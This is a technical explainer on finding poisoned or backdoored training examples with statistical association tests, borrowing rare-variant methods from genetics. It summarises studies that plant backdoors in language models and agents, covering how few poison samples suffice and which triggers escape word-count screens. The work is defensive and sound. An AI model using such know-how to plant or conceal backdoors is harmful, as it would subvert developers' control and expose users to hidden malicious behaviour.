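# Detecting Poisoned or Backdoored Training Examples with Statistical Association Tests

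## Poisoned training data and the question an association test asks

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a few training examples so that a machine-learning model does something its developer did not intend. Many such attacks aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns from the poisoned examples and shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a topic or a pattern in an image. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor, which is one reason to search the training set itself.

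One way to search for poisoned training data is with an association test, which compares the examples that have some property with those that lack it and measures whether an unwanted outcome occurs with the property more often than chance would explain. Geneticists developed many of these tests to link rare DNA variants to diseases. Finding a trigger that appears in only a handful of examples among millions is a similar problem.

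### A rare word in film reviews

Suppose a training set holds 20,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. An attacker picks 20 negative reviews, inserts the word "quincunx" into each and changes their labels to positive. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat the word as praise, and anyone who knows this trigger can then get a negative review classified as positive. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did much the same with images of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7.

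These are changed-label attacks. Their weakness is that anyone who looks at a poisoned example can see that its label is wrong. In an unchanged-label attack, every label is correct. The attacker writes 20 favourable reviews containing "quincunx" and relies on the model to connect the word with the label. This is harder to do because the model can fit such reviews from the praise in them and ignore the trigger. Clarke and colleagues point to earlier work on images that overcame this problem by weakening the natural features. The equivalent in a review would be lukewarm praise.

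A test of the word against the label cannot distinguish the two attacks, because both produce 20 reviews with the word, all labeled positive. A search for labels that clash with the text catches only the changed-label attack.

### From a table of counts to a p-value

A feature is any yes-or-no property of a training example, here "contains the word quincunx". The *r* examples that have it are its carriers. The outcome is the quantity under test, here a positive label. If the training set has equal numbers of positive and negative labels after the attack, the counts are as follows.

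| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "quincunx" | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Does not contain it | 9,980 | 10,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The null hypothesis is that the feature is unrelated to the outcome. If it holds, carriers are positive at the background rate *p*0, the share of examples that show the outcome when the feature has no effect. Here *p*0 is one half, so about ten of the 20 carriers should be positive. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one in the table. The probability of 20 positives out of 20 is about 0.5²⁰, or one in a million. Fisher's exact test, which accounts for the table's fixed row and column totals, gives 9.4 × 10⁻⁷.

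That would be strong evidence if the auditor had tested only one word, but it is weaker when the auditor has tested every word. If the reviews contain 50,000 different words, chance alone could flag as many as 2,500 clean ones at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The new cut-off is 0.05 / 50,000 = 10⁻⁶, and the p-value for "quincunx" is just below it. The word would fail if the auditor also looked for words that go with negative labels, since a two-sided test doubles the p-value. It would also fail if one innocent reviewer had used it in a negative review, because 20 positives out of 21 carriers gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, ten times the cut-off.

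Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that is present. It depends on the strength of the effect and rises steeply with the number of carriers, *r*. With 20 carriers, all 20 must be positive for the p-value to fall below 10⁻⁶. If a word's carriers are positive 90% of the time, this happens with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 40 carriers, 35 positives are enough, and the power is 79%.

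An auditor who plans to read everything the test flags can tolerate some false positives, and may prefer to control the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of flagged items that are clean. At a rate of 10%, a list of 40 flagged words would contain four clean ones on average. This looser standard helps most when there are many real effects to find. If one trigger word is the only real effect among 50,000 words tested, the usual procedure gives a cut-off close to Bonferroni's.

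### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

So *r* matters a great deal, and an attacker has some control over it. For language models the important stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, most of it from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an implausible volume of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

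They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. Three random seeds for each combination made 72 models in total.

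The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a keyword and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the keyword and then random tokens. The team measured the perplexity of each model's continuations (how improbable each token was on average) on 300 test passages, with and without the keyword. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's.

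Souly and colleagues found that the success of two other backdoors also depended on the number of poisoned examples. The first made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, with poisoned examples at rates from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. The second, planted by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of prompts and answers), made chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to this attack's success.

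The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish attack, and harder behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made 161 fine-tuning runs to plant a backdoor in a tool-using agent, and no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired it reliably. Even 700-odd examples that made up nearly half of the data were too few, so the count again mattered more than the proportion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 2,500 documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens to make an agent run a malicious command. In their single run, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts after clean post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent), even with 32 attempts allowed at each prompt. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training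 at all, and Anthropic called it an open question whether the pattern would hold for larger models and more complex behaviours.

The near-constant count was found for targeted backdoors. Poisoning can also make a model worse at predicting clean text, and this damage does depend on the poisoned share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured the damage and found that it grows roughly as a power of that share.

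It is less clear why the amount of clean data has so little effect on whether a backdoor works. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a mechanism in a model of a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can adapt the feature it responds to, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows as the inverse fourth root of the poisoned fraction, rather than the inverse square root. Cutting the fraction by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times stronger instead of 100 times. This makes diluting the poison with clean data a weak defence. However, at a fixed trigger strength the formula still requires a fixed poisoned fraction, so it does not quite predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough.

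The number of carriers, *r*, can stay the same while the corpus grows, but in the review example this barely weakens the test. If all the carriers show the outcome, the p-value is close to the background rate *p*0 raised to the power *r*, and the number of other examples hardly affects it. With 250 carriers and a background rate of one half, the p-value would be around 10⁻⁷⁵, small enough to survive a correction for any number of features an auditor could test. Detection is harder when the trigger is not a single string. In some of the experiments of Hu and colleagues, it was a family of file paths with one element in common, and testing each exact path would have split the carriers into many small groups. Fine-tuning sets may also hold far fewer poisoned examples, and the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments have no label to count.

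### The correspondence with genetics

In a genetic association study, each row of the data is a person, each column is a variant (a place where people's DNA differs), and the outcome is a disease or a measurement such as height. Training data can be arranged in the same form, with a training example in each row, a feature in each column, and an unwanted behaviour as the outcome. *Recent advances and challenges of rare variant association analysis* (Chen, Coombes and Larson, 2022) describes the simplest test for a disease as Fisher's exact test on a two-by-two table of carrier status against disease status.

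Genetic association studies face similar difficulties. A test of one rare variant has little power because few people carry it, and larger studies find more distinct rare variants and so require more tests. Geneticists therefore pool the variants within a gene, either by adding them up (a burden test) or by testing whether their effects vary around zero (SKAT is the standard method). They also have to account for ancestry, because a variant that is common in one population will seem to cause any disease that is common there for other reasons. Differences between sources can cause the same problem in a corpus. If one website publishes mostly favourable reviews, the words it uses often will be associated with positive labels even if nobody has poisoned the data.

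However, poisoned text can be much rarer than 0.05%, which Chen and colleagues give as a conventional upper limit for an "ultra-rare" genetic variant. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, its share of tokens was about 300 times smaller than that. More data also doesn't help in the same way. Doubling the number of participants in a genetic study should roughly double the number of carriers of a given variant, but doubling a corpus with clean text adds no poisoned documents. Unlike a geneticist, though, a developer can repeat the training with some of the examples removed.

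### Two ways to lay out the data

The first layout, used in the review example, has a row for each training example and a column for each feature. An entry is 1 if the example has the feature and 0 if not. With 20,000 reviews and 50,000 words, the table has a billion entries, nearly all zero. The outcome is another column, with one value per example. The test takes little compute and doesn't require training a model unless one is needed to compute the outcome. But the association is observational, so it can be confounded, as associations in genetics can be by ancestry, and a feature that appears in only one example (a singleton) has only one row of evidence.

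In the second layout, each row is a model trained on a random subset of the data, and each column stands for one training example. The entry is 1 if the model's training set included that example. The outcome is something the auditor measures on the finished model, such as how often it misbehaves on a set of prompts. A linear model that predicts this outcome from the inclusion columns is called a datamodel. If the auditor trains 500 models on random halves of the 20,000 reviews, each review is in the training sets of about 250 models. This is as true of a review with a unique word as of any other, so rarity in the original data no longer matters. Because chance alone decides which examples are included, an association between an example's presence and the behaviour reflects a causal effect, apart from sampling error.

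The test requires 500 training runs, and findings from the poisoning experiments make its results harder to interpret. Each model would be retrained on about 125 of the 250 poisoned documents, close to the 100 at which Souly and colleagues saw no backdoor, so most of the models might have no backdoor behaviour to explain. Training is also noisy near such a threshold. In one setting Pallakonda and colleagues tried, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

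A third complication is that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. When Clarke and colleagues trained their digit classifier on the patched images without clean counterparts, it classified 9.8% of patched test digits from other classes as 7s. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. They attribute the increase to the clean images letting the model separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the digit. In a table of retrained models, clean examples could therefore show a positive association with the backdoor. The second layout measures influence on the behaviour, which can come from clean examples as well as tampered ones.

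### Choosing the outcome

Either layout needs an outcome. A labelled data set comes with one, but free text, such as a web page in a pretraining corpus, has no label, so the auditor first has to define a quantity to test. There are four main candidates.

- The label, where there is one. This requires no model and no extra measurement, only the training set of a classifier or of something similar.
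- A property of the response, such as whether an answer complies with a harmful request, changes language midway or contains a system command. The auditor needs some idea of the behaviour to look for and a reliable way to score it. For compliance with harmful requests Souly and colleagues used another language model as the grader.
- The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the example. This requires access to a suitable model, preferably one that has not trained on the suspect data, since a model that has may predict the poisoned examples well. A high loss marks an example as unusual, which is also true of a page full of typing errors. Averages over a whole training run are less use still: the four runs of Pallakonda and colleagues with such different attack success finished within 0.007 of each other in training loss.
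- A behaviour score from a trained model. This is the natural outcome for the second layout, and it requires a finished model for every row, a set of prompts and a scorer. Some behaviours demand further training before anyone can measure them. A model fresh from pretraining continues harmful text as readily as any other text, so a backdoor for harmful compliance shows up only after the developer has taught the model to refuse.

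For some attacks, the outcomes that take little compute to measure are uninformative. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German, had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and kept only responses that were plain lists. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists together with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The new model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. No response in the training data contained a German word, so the effect exists only in the trained model, and an outcome such as "the response is in German" would be zero in every row of the first layout.

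A behaviour score will miss a backdoor if the test prompts don't contain its trigger. On prompts that did not mention Michael, the rate of German answers was 0%, and the agents of Hu and colleagues almost never produced the malicious command on clean prompts. An auditor who tests retrained models on ordinary prompts will therefore get scores at or near zero, and can't add the trigger because the audit is meant to find it. If the deployed model has already misbehaved on a known prompt, however, the auditor can give that prompt to every retrained model and test the answers against the training examples each model saw.

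## Testing one feature at a time against the labels

When training examples have labels, an auditor can run the "quincunx" test on every word in the data set, or more usually on every token. For each token, the auditor counts the examples that contain it, finds the share of them with a given label, and measures how far this share is from the background rate. The auditor then ranks the tokens by that measure and deletes the examples containing the most extreme ones before training.

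### The z-score

If a share *p̂* of a token's *r* carriers have the label, the token's score is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*0) / √(*p*0(1 − *p*0) / *r*)

The numerator is the observed share minus the background rate. The denominator is the standard deviation of the share under the null hypothesis, assuming the carriers' labels are independent of one another. Multiplying both by *r* turns the numerator into the score statistic, which is the number of carriers with the label minus the number expected.

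"Quincunx" has 20 carriers, all positive, and *p*0 is one half. The gap is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5/√20, or 0.11, so *z* is 4.5. At this background rate, *z* equals √*r* for any trigger whose carriers all have the target label, so 250 carriers give a *z* of 15.8, and reaching 18 takes 324. A rarer target label raises *z* for the same number of carriers. With four equally common labels, *z* is √(3*r*), and 108 carriers give 18. For comparison, the Bonferroni cut-off of 10⁻⁶ for 50,000 words corresponds to a *z* of about 4.75.

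These figures are for a trigger that appears only in poisoned examples. If *k* poisoned examples and *m* clean ones contain it, and half of the clean ones have the target label, the score falls to *k*/√(*k* + *m*). An invented word in 250 poisoned reviews scores 15.8, but a word that also appears in 10,000 clean reviews scores only 2.5. This camouflage also weakens the backdoor, because training on the clean negative reviews makes the model less likely to treat the word as praise.

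The auditor should count each carrier once, even if the feature appears in it several times. A word that appears three times in one review still has only one label there, so the repeats are not independent evidence. The auditor also estimates the background rate from data that the attacker may have altered, which can lower a trigger's score. If an attacker switches a fifth of a balanced data set to the target label, that label's share rises from 50% to 70%, and the score of a perfect trigger drops from √*r* to about 0.65√*r*. With that much poison, *r* is usually large enough that the drop doesn't matter.

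### When the normal approximation fails

The usual way to turn *z* into a p-value is to treat *z* as a draw from a normal distribution, which is accurate only when *r* is large. For "quincunx" this gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, about four times the exact value, so the word would miss the cut-off.

The error is much worse, and in the other direction, when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 1% of the answers in a fine-tuning set contain a system command, and that a token appears in 20 examples, three of which have such an answer. The expected number is 0.2, *z* is 6.3, and the normal approximation gives a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The exact binomial probability of three or more is 0.001. A data set with several thousand clean tokens of this frequency would therefore produce several false alarms with approximate p-values of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ or less.

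A common rule of thumb is that the expected numbers of carriers with and without the outcome should both be at least five. That rule is meant for p-values near 0.05, and a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ requires larger numbers. The exact binomial test avoids the problem by adding up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses it for the related task of checking whether a model was trained on a corpus in which the tester had planted a secret prompt and response. The test counts how many tokens of the secret response appear among the model's top predictions. For the top 20 out of a vocabulary of 50,000, the background rate is 0.0004, which is far too low for a normal approximation when the response is short.

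The binomial test treats *p*0 as known, even though the auditor calculated it from totals that include the carriers. Fisher's exact test accounts for this. The difference is negligible for a word in 20 reviews out of 20,000, but it matters if the carriers make up a fifth of the data.

### Ordinary words that go with a label

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) originally proposed the screen for finding artefacts rather than for security. Artefacts are words that let a model guess the label without understanding the text. The paper's premise was that no single word should predict the label in a real test of understanding, because even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic review.

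They then modelled how the people who build a data set break this rule. Suppose someone draws examples from an unbiased pool and rejects each negative example that contains a certain word with probability *q*. Half of the pool's examples with that word are positive, and all of these are kept. Of the negative half, a fraction 1 − *q* is kept. Positives therefore make up 1/(2 − *q*) of the kept examples that contain the word.

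That formula doesn't include the size of the data set, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the bias, but it does make the bias easier to detect. With *q* = 0.1, the positive share is 52.6%, which would go unnoticed in 100 carriers but gives a *z* of 4.75 with about 8,100. In larger data sets, the auditor therefore has to sort through more words that test as significant, even if nobody has poisoned anything.

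Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They set *p*0 to one third and used a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words, and a very large number of words were still significantly associated with a label. "Nobody" was an extreme case, appearing almost entirely in contradictions. But the highest-scoring words for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are only slightly unbalanced but extremely common. Models learn such associations. When a model trained on SNLI was given single words as input, the 50 highest-scoring words for a label raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 lowest-scoring ones.

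For an auditor looking for poison, all these words are false alarms, and they can easily score higher than the trigger. If 1,000 of the 20,000 reviews contain "excellent" and 80% of those are positive, the word scores 19, compared with 4.5 for "quincunx". Deleting the positive reviews that contain "excellent" would remove 800 honest reviews.

A correction for multiple testing does not remove false alarms like "excellent", whose link with praise is real and only becomes more significant with more data. The correction deals with coincidences, which are a separate source of false alarms. Many tokens will go with a label by accident when the vocabulary is large and the data set finite, as Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*. If a word appears in five examples, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five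 are positive. The *z*-score ranks such words low (√5, or about 2.2), whereas a ranking by the share of positive examples alone would put them at the top.

The auditor also cannot simply exempt words that express an opinion. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "genuine" tokens such as "excellent", which bear on the label, from "spurious" ones such as "performances", which merely tend to appear in favourable reviews. A trigger is spurious in this sense, but so are many innocent words. The paper proposes scoring a token's spuriousness by comparing its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation before and after fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues tested this on product reviews filtered so that "movie" appeared only in negative ones. After fine-tuning, the word's neighbours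 changed from words like "film" and "music" to words like "disappointing", and its score was 67.4, against 0.09 in unfiltered data. The score would help to rule out "excellent" as a trigger, since its neighbours are presumably words of praise from the start, but "performances" could still look like one.

A better remedy may be to give every token its own background rate. If "excellent" is positive 80% of the time in a trusted set of reviews, then 80% in the suspect set is not unusual. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies the same idea to the model instead of the data. Its method scores each token by how much fine-tuning changed a layer's response to it. Raw scores are of little use, because largely the same tokens stand out in two unrelated clean fine-tuned models (correlation 0.78). The method therefore standardises each token's score against a small group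 of clean models, and without this step it recovers no trigger. Correcting word counts this way would require clean text of the same kind as the suspect data, which an auditor may not have.

### Tests on four poisoned data sets

He, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of the *z*-score as a defence in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. They used four data sets: SST-2 (67,349 snippets of film reviews), OLID (11,916 social-media posts, offensive or not), AG News (108,000 news items in four topics) and QNLI (100,000 pairs of a question and a sentence that may answer it). In the main experiments they poisoned 20% of each set and changed the labels of the poisoned examples to the target label. The rare-word attack inserted nonsense tokens such as "cf" and "tq". The sentence attack inserted "I watched this movie" into the film reviews and "no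 cross, no crown" into the other texts. The paraphrase attack rewrote each text to fit an unusual sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the examples that remained after screening.

They treated a token as suspicious if its *z*-score was at least 18 standard deviations from the mean, apparently using the mean and standard deviation of all the tokens' *z*-scores. This cut-off equals *z* = 18 only if the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as they would if no word were related to the label. Real words are related to it, so the spread is probably wider. If the mean were 0 but the standard deviation were 1.5, the cut-off would be *z* = 27, and at a background rate of one half a perfect trigger would have to appear in 729 examples to reach it. They chose 18 after seeing where the outliers fell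 in preliminary experiments, and later found that higher cut-offs changed the error rates little.

The table gives percentages for the screen on words alone and for a combined screen that first removes examples with suspicious sentence structures. Attack success is for BERT trained on the data left after the combined screen. The last column gives the attack success for a model trained without poisoned examples. It is above zero because any classifier makes some mistakes.

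| Data set and attack | Words: poison missed | Words: clean data removed | Combined: poison missed | Combined: clean data removed | Attack success after combined screen | Same, never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| SST-2, sentence | 0.0 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| SST-2, paraphrase | 1.2 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
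| OLID, rare words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| OLID, sentence | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| OLID, paraphrase | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 24.1 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| AG News, rare words | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AG News, sentence | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| AG News, paraphrase | 25.9 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 32.1 | 99.5 | 4.1 |
| QNLI, rare words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
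| QNLI, sentence | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| QNLI, paraphrase | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 10.2 | 19.1 | 3.9 |

Without the screen, every attack succeeded at least 95.9% of the time. When the attack inserted words or sentences, the word count alone found essentially all of the poisoned examples. The number of clean examples removed along with them varied a lot. Nonsense tokens hardly ever occur in clean text, so deleting the examples that contained them removed few clean ones. "I watched this movie" consists of words that are very common in film reviews, which is probably why a quarter of the clean SST-2 examples were deleted too. Even so, the classifiers' accuracy on clean test data fell by less than 0.2 points on average.

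The AG News paraphrase result shows why the share of poison removed can mislead. The combined screen missed only 7.2% of the poison, but attack success was 99.5%, compared with 99.8% without any screen. The poison made up a fifth of AG News, or 21,600 examples, so roughly 1,550 poisoned examples survived, about 2% of the remaining data. These were enough to keep the backdoor working, as one would expect if a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. On QNLI, 0.5% of the poison escaped, which is about 100 examples. Attack success after filtering was 19.1% for BERT but 60.3% for RoBERTa, a comparable model, so a screen that is good enough for one model may not be enough for another.

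He and colleagues also tested the word screen on the paraphrase attack with less poison. On SST-2 at a rate of 1%, it missed 17.1% of the poison and removed 18.7% of the clean data, and attack success fell from 75.6% to 38.2%. With 5% and 10% poison it missed less than 1%, and attack success was 20.8% and 23.9%. On QNLI it missed at most 0.7% at any rate, and attack success was 4.4%, 5.3% and 7.2% for 1%, 5% and 10% poison. (The error rates at 5% and at 10% are identical for the two data sets, which may be a copying error.)

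These percentages are low, but they correspond to large counts. One per cent of SST-2 is about 670 poisoned examples, so the experiments don't show how well the screen detects triggers with 20 carriers, or even 250. The large counts also explain why the screen worked when the triggers were common words. With 13,500 poisoned examples, a trigger word stands out even if 10,000 clean examples contain it.

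### Sentence structure as a feature

A feature can also be a grammatical structure. To catch paraphrase attacks, He and colleagues parsed every sentence and recorded the path through its grammatical tree from the root to each word's part of speech. They then computed a *z*-score for each path, as for a token.

On its own, this screen missed between 0.5% and 10.6% of the paraphrased poison and removed 7.3% to 25.0% of the clean data. It often flags clean sentences because English has a limited number of common structures, and clean and poisoned sentences share most of them. It was nearly useless against the rare-word attack, missing 49% to 84% of the poison while still discarding 15% to 38% of the clean examples. For the paraphrase attack on AG News, adding it to the word screen cut the missed poison from 25.9% to 7.2% but raised the loss of clean data from 12.1% to 32.1%, and the backdoor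 still worked.

The word screen did surprisingly well against an attack that paraphrases sentences into a new structure and has no fixed trigger word. The paraphrases that He and colleagues give as examples open with "when" or "if", so the new structure also affects which words appear. Screening pairs of adjacent words worked less well. It caught the inserted sentence, but the rare-word attack on SST-2 still succeeded 100% of the time, presumably because a token inserted at a random position has different neighbours each time, which splits the poisoned examples among hundreds of pairs, each too rare to stand out.

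### Later tests and fine-tuning data

The 2023 results have held up for the attacks they covered. In *SEEP*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) reran the screen with the same threshold and a 20% poisoning rate, and it missed at most 1.5% of the examples with inserted words or sentences. They also tested it on an attack that replaces words with synonyms chosen by a trained model. The screen missed 24% to 82% of those poisoned examples, and the attack success rate remained between 94% and 99%.

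A similar count can work on fine-tuning sets of prompts and answers if the answers fall into a few classes. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) fine-tuned a small model to answer whether film reviews were positive. They inserted "Seriously." between the text and the question in 5% of the positive reviews, leaving the answers unchanged. They then scored each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in positive examples to its frequency in negative ones. "Seriously" had the highest score, 2.71, but the next word was close at 2.34.

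After ranking the words, they inserted the top ones one at a time into negative reviews and checked whether the model changed its answer. "Seriously" changed 91% of the poisoned model's answers but only 0.1% for a model trained on clean data, and the other nine words in the top ten had much less effect. This step is good at ruling out words like "excellent", since one word of praise rarely outweighs a whole negative review. However, it requires a trained model and can fail when the trigger is a phrase. In another of their experiments, "tell me seriously" worked on 99% of reviews, but "seriously" alone worked on only 21%. Testing every pair and triple from a shortlist of 100 words would mean 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, even ignoring word order.

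Raghuram and colleagues also found that changed-label attacks require a looser threshold, which means a longer list of words to try. One such attack added "Give your honest opinion." to just 20 negative reviews, relabelled them as positive, and succeeded on every review in all four test sets. A word that appeared only in those 20 reviews would score about 4.5, and "honest" and "opinion" will score lower because clean reviews contain them too, so the 18-standard-deviation cut-off would miss this attack.

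Free-text answers have no labels to count words against, and recent methods for such data use other signals. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups suspicious examples by the words in their responses. It assumes that poisoned examples share the same malicious output and so form tight clusters. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data by the gradients that individual examples produce, with a default poisoning rate of 10%. Its baselines use hidden states, gradients or a language model's perplexity, and none counts words against labels. Word counts can still help when the trigger is explicit. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), word-frequency filtering caught most of an ordinary backdoor data set, but no defence detected more than 6% of the paper's own, subtler poison.

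## Testing groups of rare features together

An attacker can spread one backdoor over many trigger words, or over many spellings of one word, so that each appears in only a few training examples. Tests of single features then have almost no power. Geneticists have the same problem with most rare variants. In an example from *Computational Genomics in the Era of Precision Medicine*, a study of 1,500 patients and 1,500 healthy people would detect a variant that has a frequency of 0.5% and triples the risk of disease only about 5% of the time at the usual genome-wide significance cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

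Pooling the variants in a gene raises statistical power if several of them affect the disease. The two main families of pooled test are burden tests, which add the variants up, and variance-component tests such as SKAT (the sequence kernel association test), which test whether the effects vary around zero. There seems to be no published study of either kind on a poisoned training set. They are not an established defence, because the case for using them is based only on derivation and experience in genetics.

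### The null model and the score statistics

Both families start from a null model, which predicts each example's outcome from everything except the features under test. The other known properties of an example are its covariates. In genetics these might be age, sex and ancestry, and for a film review they might be the website it came from, its length and its date. For a yes-or-no outcome, the null model is a logistic regression:

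log(*μ*ᵢ / (1 − *μ*ᵢ)) = *α*₀ + *α*₁*X*ᵢ₁ + *α*₂*X*ᵢ₂ + …

Here *μ*ᵢ is the probability that example *i* has the outcome, and the *X*s are its covariates. Without covariates, *μ*ᵢ is the background rate *p*0 for every example. The score statistic *S*ⱼ for feature *j* is the sum of *y*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ over the feature's carriers, where *y*ᵢ is 1 if example *i* has the outcome and 0 if not.

If we add an effect *β*ⱼ for each feature to the right-hand side of the model, *S*ⱼ is the slope of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed outcomes) with respect to *β*ⱼ, at *β*ⱼ = 0. A large positive *S*ⱼ means the model would fit the data better if the feature raised the chance of the outcome.

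Wu, Lee and colleagues introduced SKAT in *Rare Variant Association Testing for Sequencing Data* (2011). They point out that testing whether all the effects are zero at once has little power when the features are rare, because the test has to estimate a separate effect for each feature. Burden tests and SKAT both reduce the problem to a single unknown. They also need only the null model, which the auditor fits once and reuses for every group. Wu and colleagues could test a whole genome for 1,000 people in seven hours on a laptop. The same method works for a continuous outcome such as a loss, with linear regression instead of logistic.

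### Two assumptions about the effects

A burden test assumes that the effects differ only by known weights, so that *β*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ*β*. There is then one unknown, *β*, and the slope of the log-likelihood in *β* is

*B* = Σ *w*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

Dividing *B* by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis gives a *z*-score. If the weights are equal and no example contains two of the features, the test is the same as the single-feature test from the previous section applied to one merged feature, "contains any of these words". A variant of the burden test always uses the merged feature, so an example with three of the words counts only once.

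SKAT treats each *β*ⱼ as a random draw with mean zero and variance *w*ⱼ²*τ*. If *τ* is zero, every effect is zero, so testing the whole group comes down to testing whether *τ* = 0. The test statistic comes from an expansion of the likelihood for small effects. Relative to its value when all effects are zero, the likelihood is approximately

1 + Σ *β*ⱼ*S*ⱼ + ½ ΣΣ *β*ⱼ*β*ₖ(*S*ⱼ*S*ₖ − *V*ⱼₖ)

where *V*ⱼₖ is the covariance of *S*ⱼ and *S*ₖ under the null hypothesis. Now average over the random effects. The terms in a single *β*ⱼ vanish because its mean is zero, and the products of two different effects vanish because the draws are independent. Only the squares remain, leaving 1 + ½*τ* Σ *w*ⱼ²(*S*ⱼ² − *V*ⱼⱼ). The data therefore favour a positive *τ* when the following quantity is larger than expected:

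*Q* = Σ *w*ⱼ²*S*ⱼ²

Squaring removes the signs, so a feature positively associated with the target label and one negatively associated with it add up in *Q*, whereas they cancel in *B*.

### Twenty tokens with five carriers each

Suppose a group contains 20 tokens, each with five carriers, and no review contains more than one of them. The background rate is one half and the weights are equal. Under the null hypothesis, each *S*ⱼ has variance 5 × ¼ = 1.25. *B* has mean zero and a standard deviation of √(100 × ¼) = 5, while *Q* has mean 20 × 1.25 = 25 and a standard deviation of about 7.1.

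The table shows three patterns. The standardised *Q* is (*Q* − 25)/7.1. The p-values come from exact binomial calculations, except for the burden test in the last row, where the normal approximation is accurate enough.

| Carriers with the target label | Burden *z* | Burden p-value | *Q* | Standardised *Q* | p-value for *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 for every token | 6.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 45 | 2.8 | 0.0085 |
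| 5 of 5 for ten tokens, 0 of 5 for the other ten | 0 | 1 | 125 | 14.1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 5 of 5 for one token, the rest as expected by chance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.7 | about 0.2 |

If the auditor divides 50,000 words into 2,500 groups of 20, the Bonferroni cut-off is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The burden test easily detects the first pattern, but SKAT misses it. Tests of single tokens would be far from significant, since four or more positives out of five occur by chance 19% of the time. The burden test misses the second pattern because exactly 50 of the 100 carriers have the target label, but SKAT detects it with a p-value far below the cut-off.

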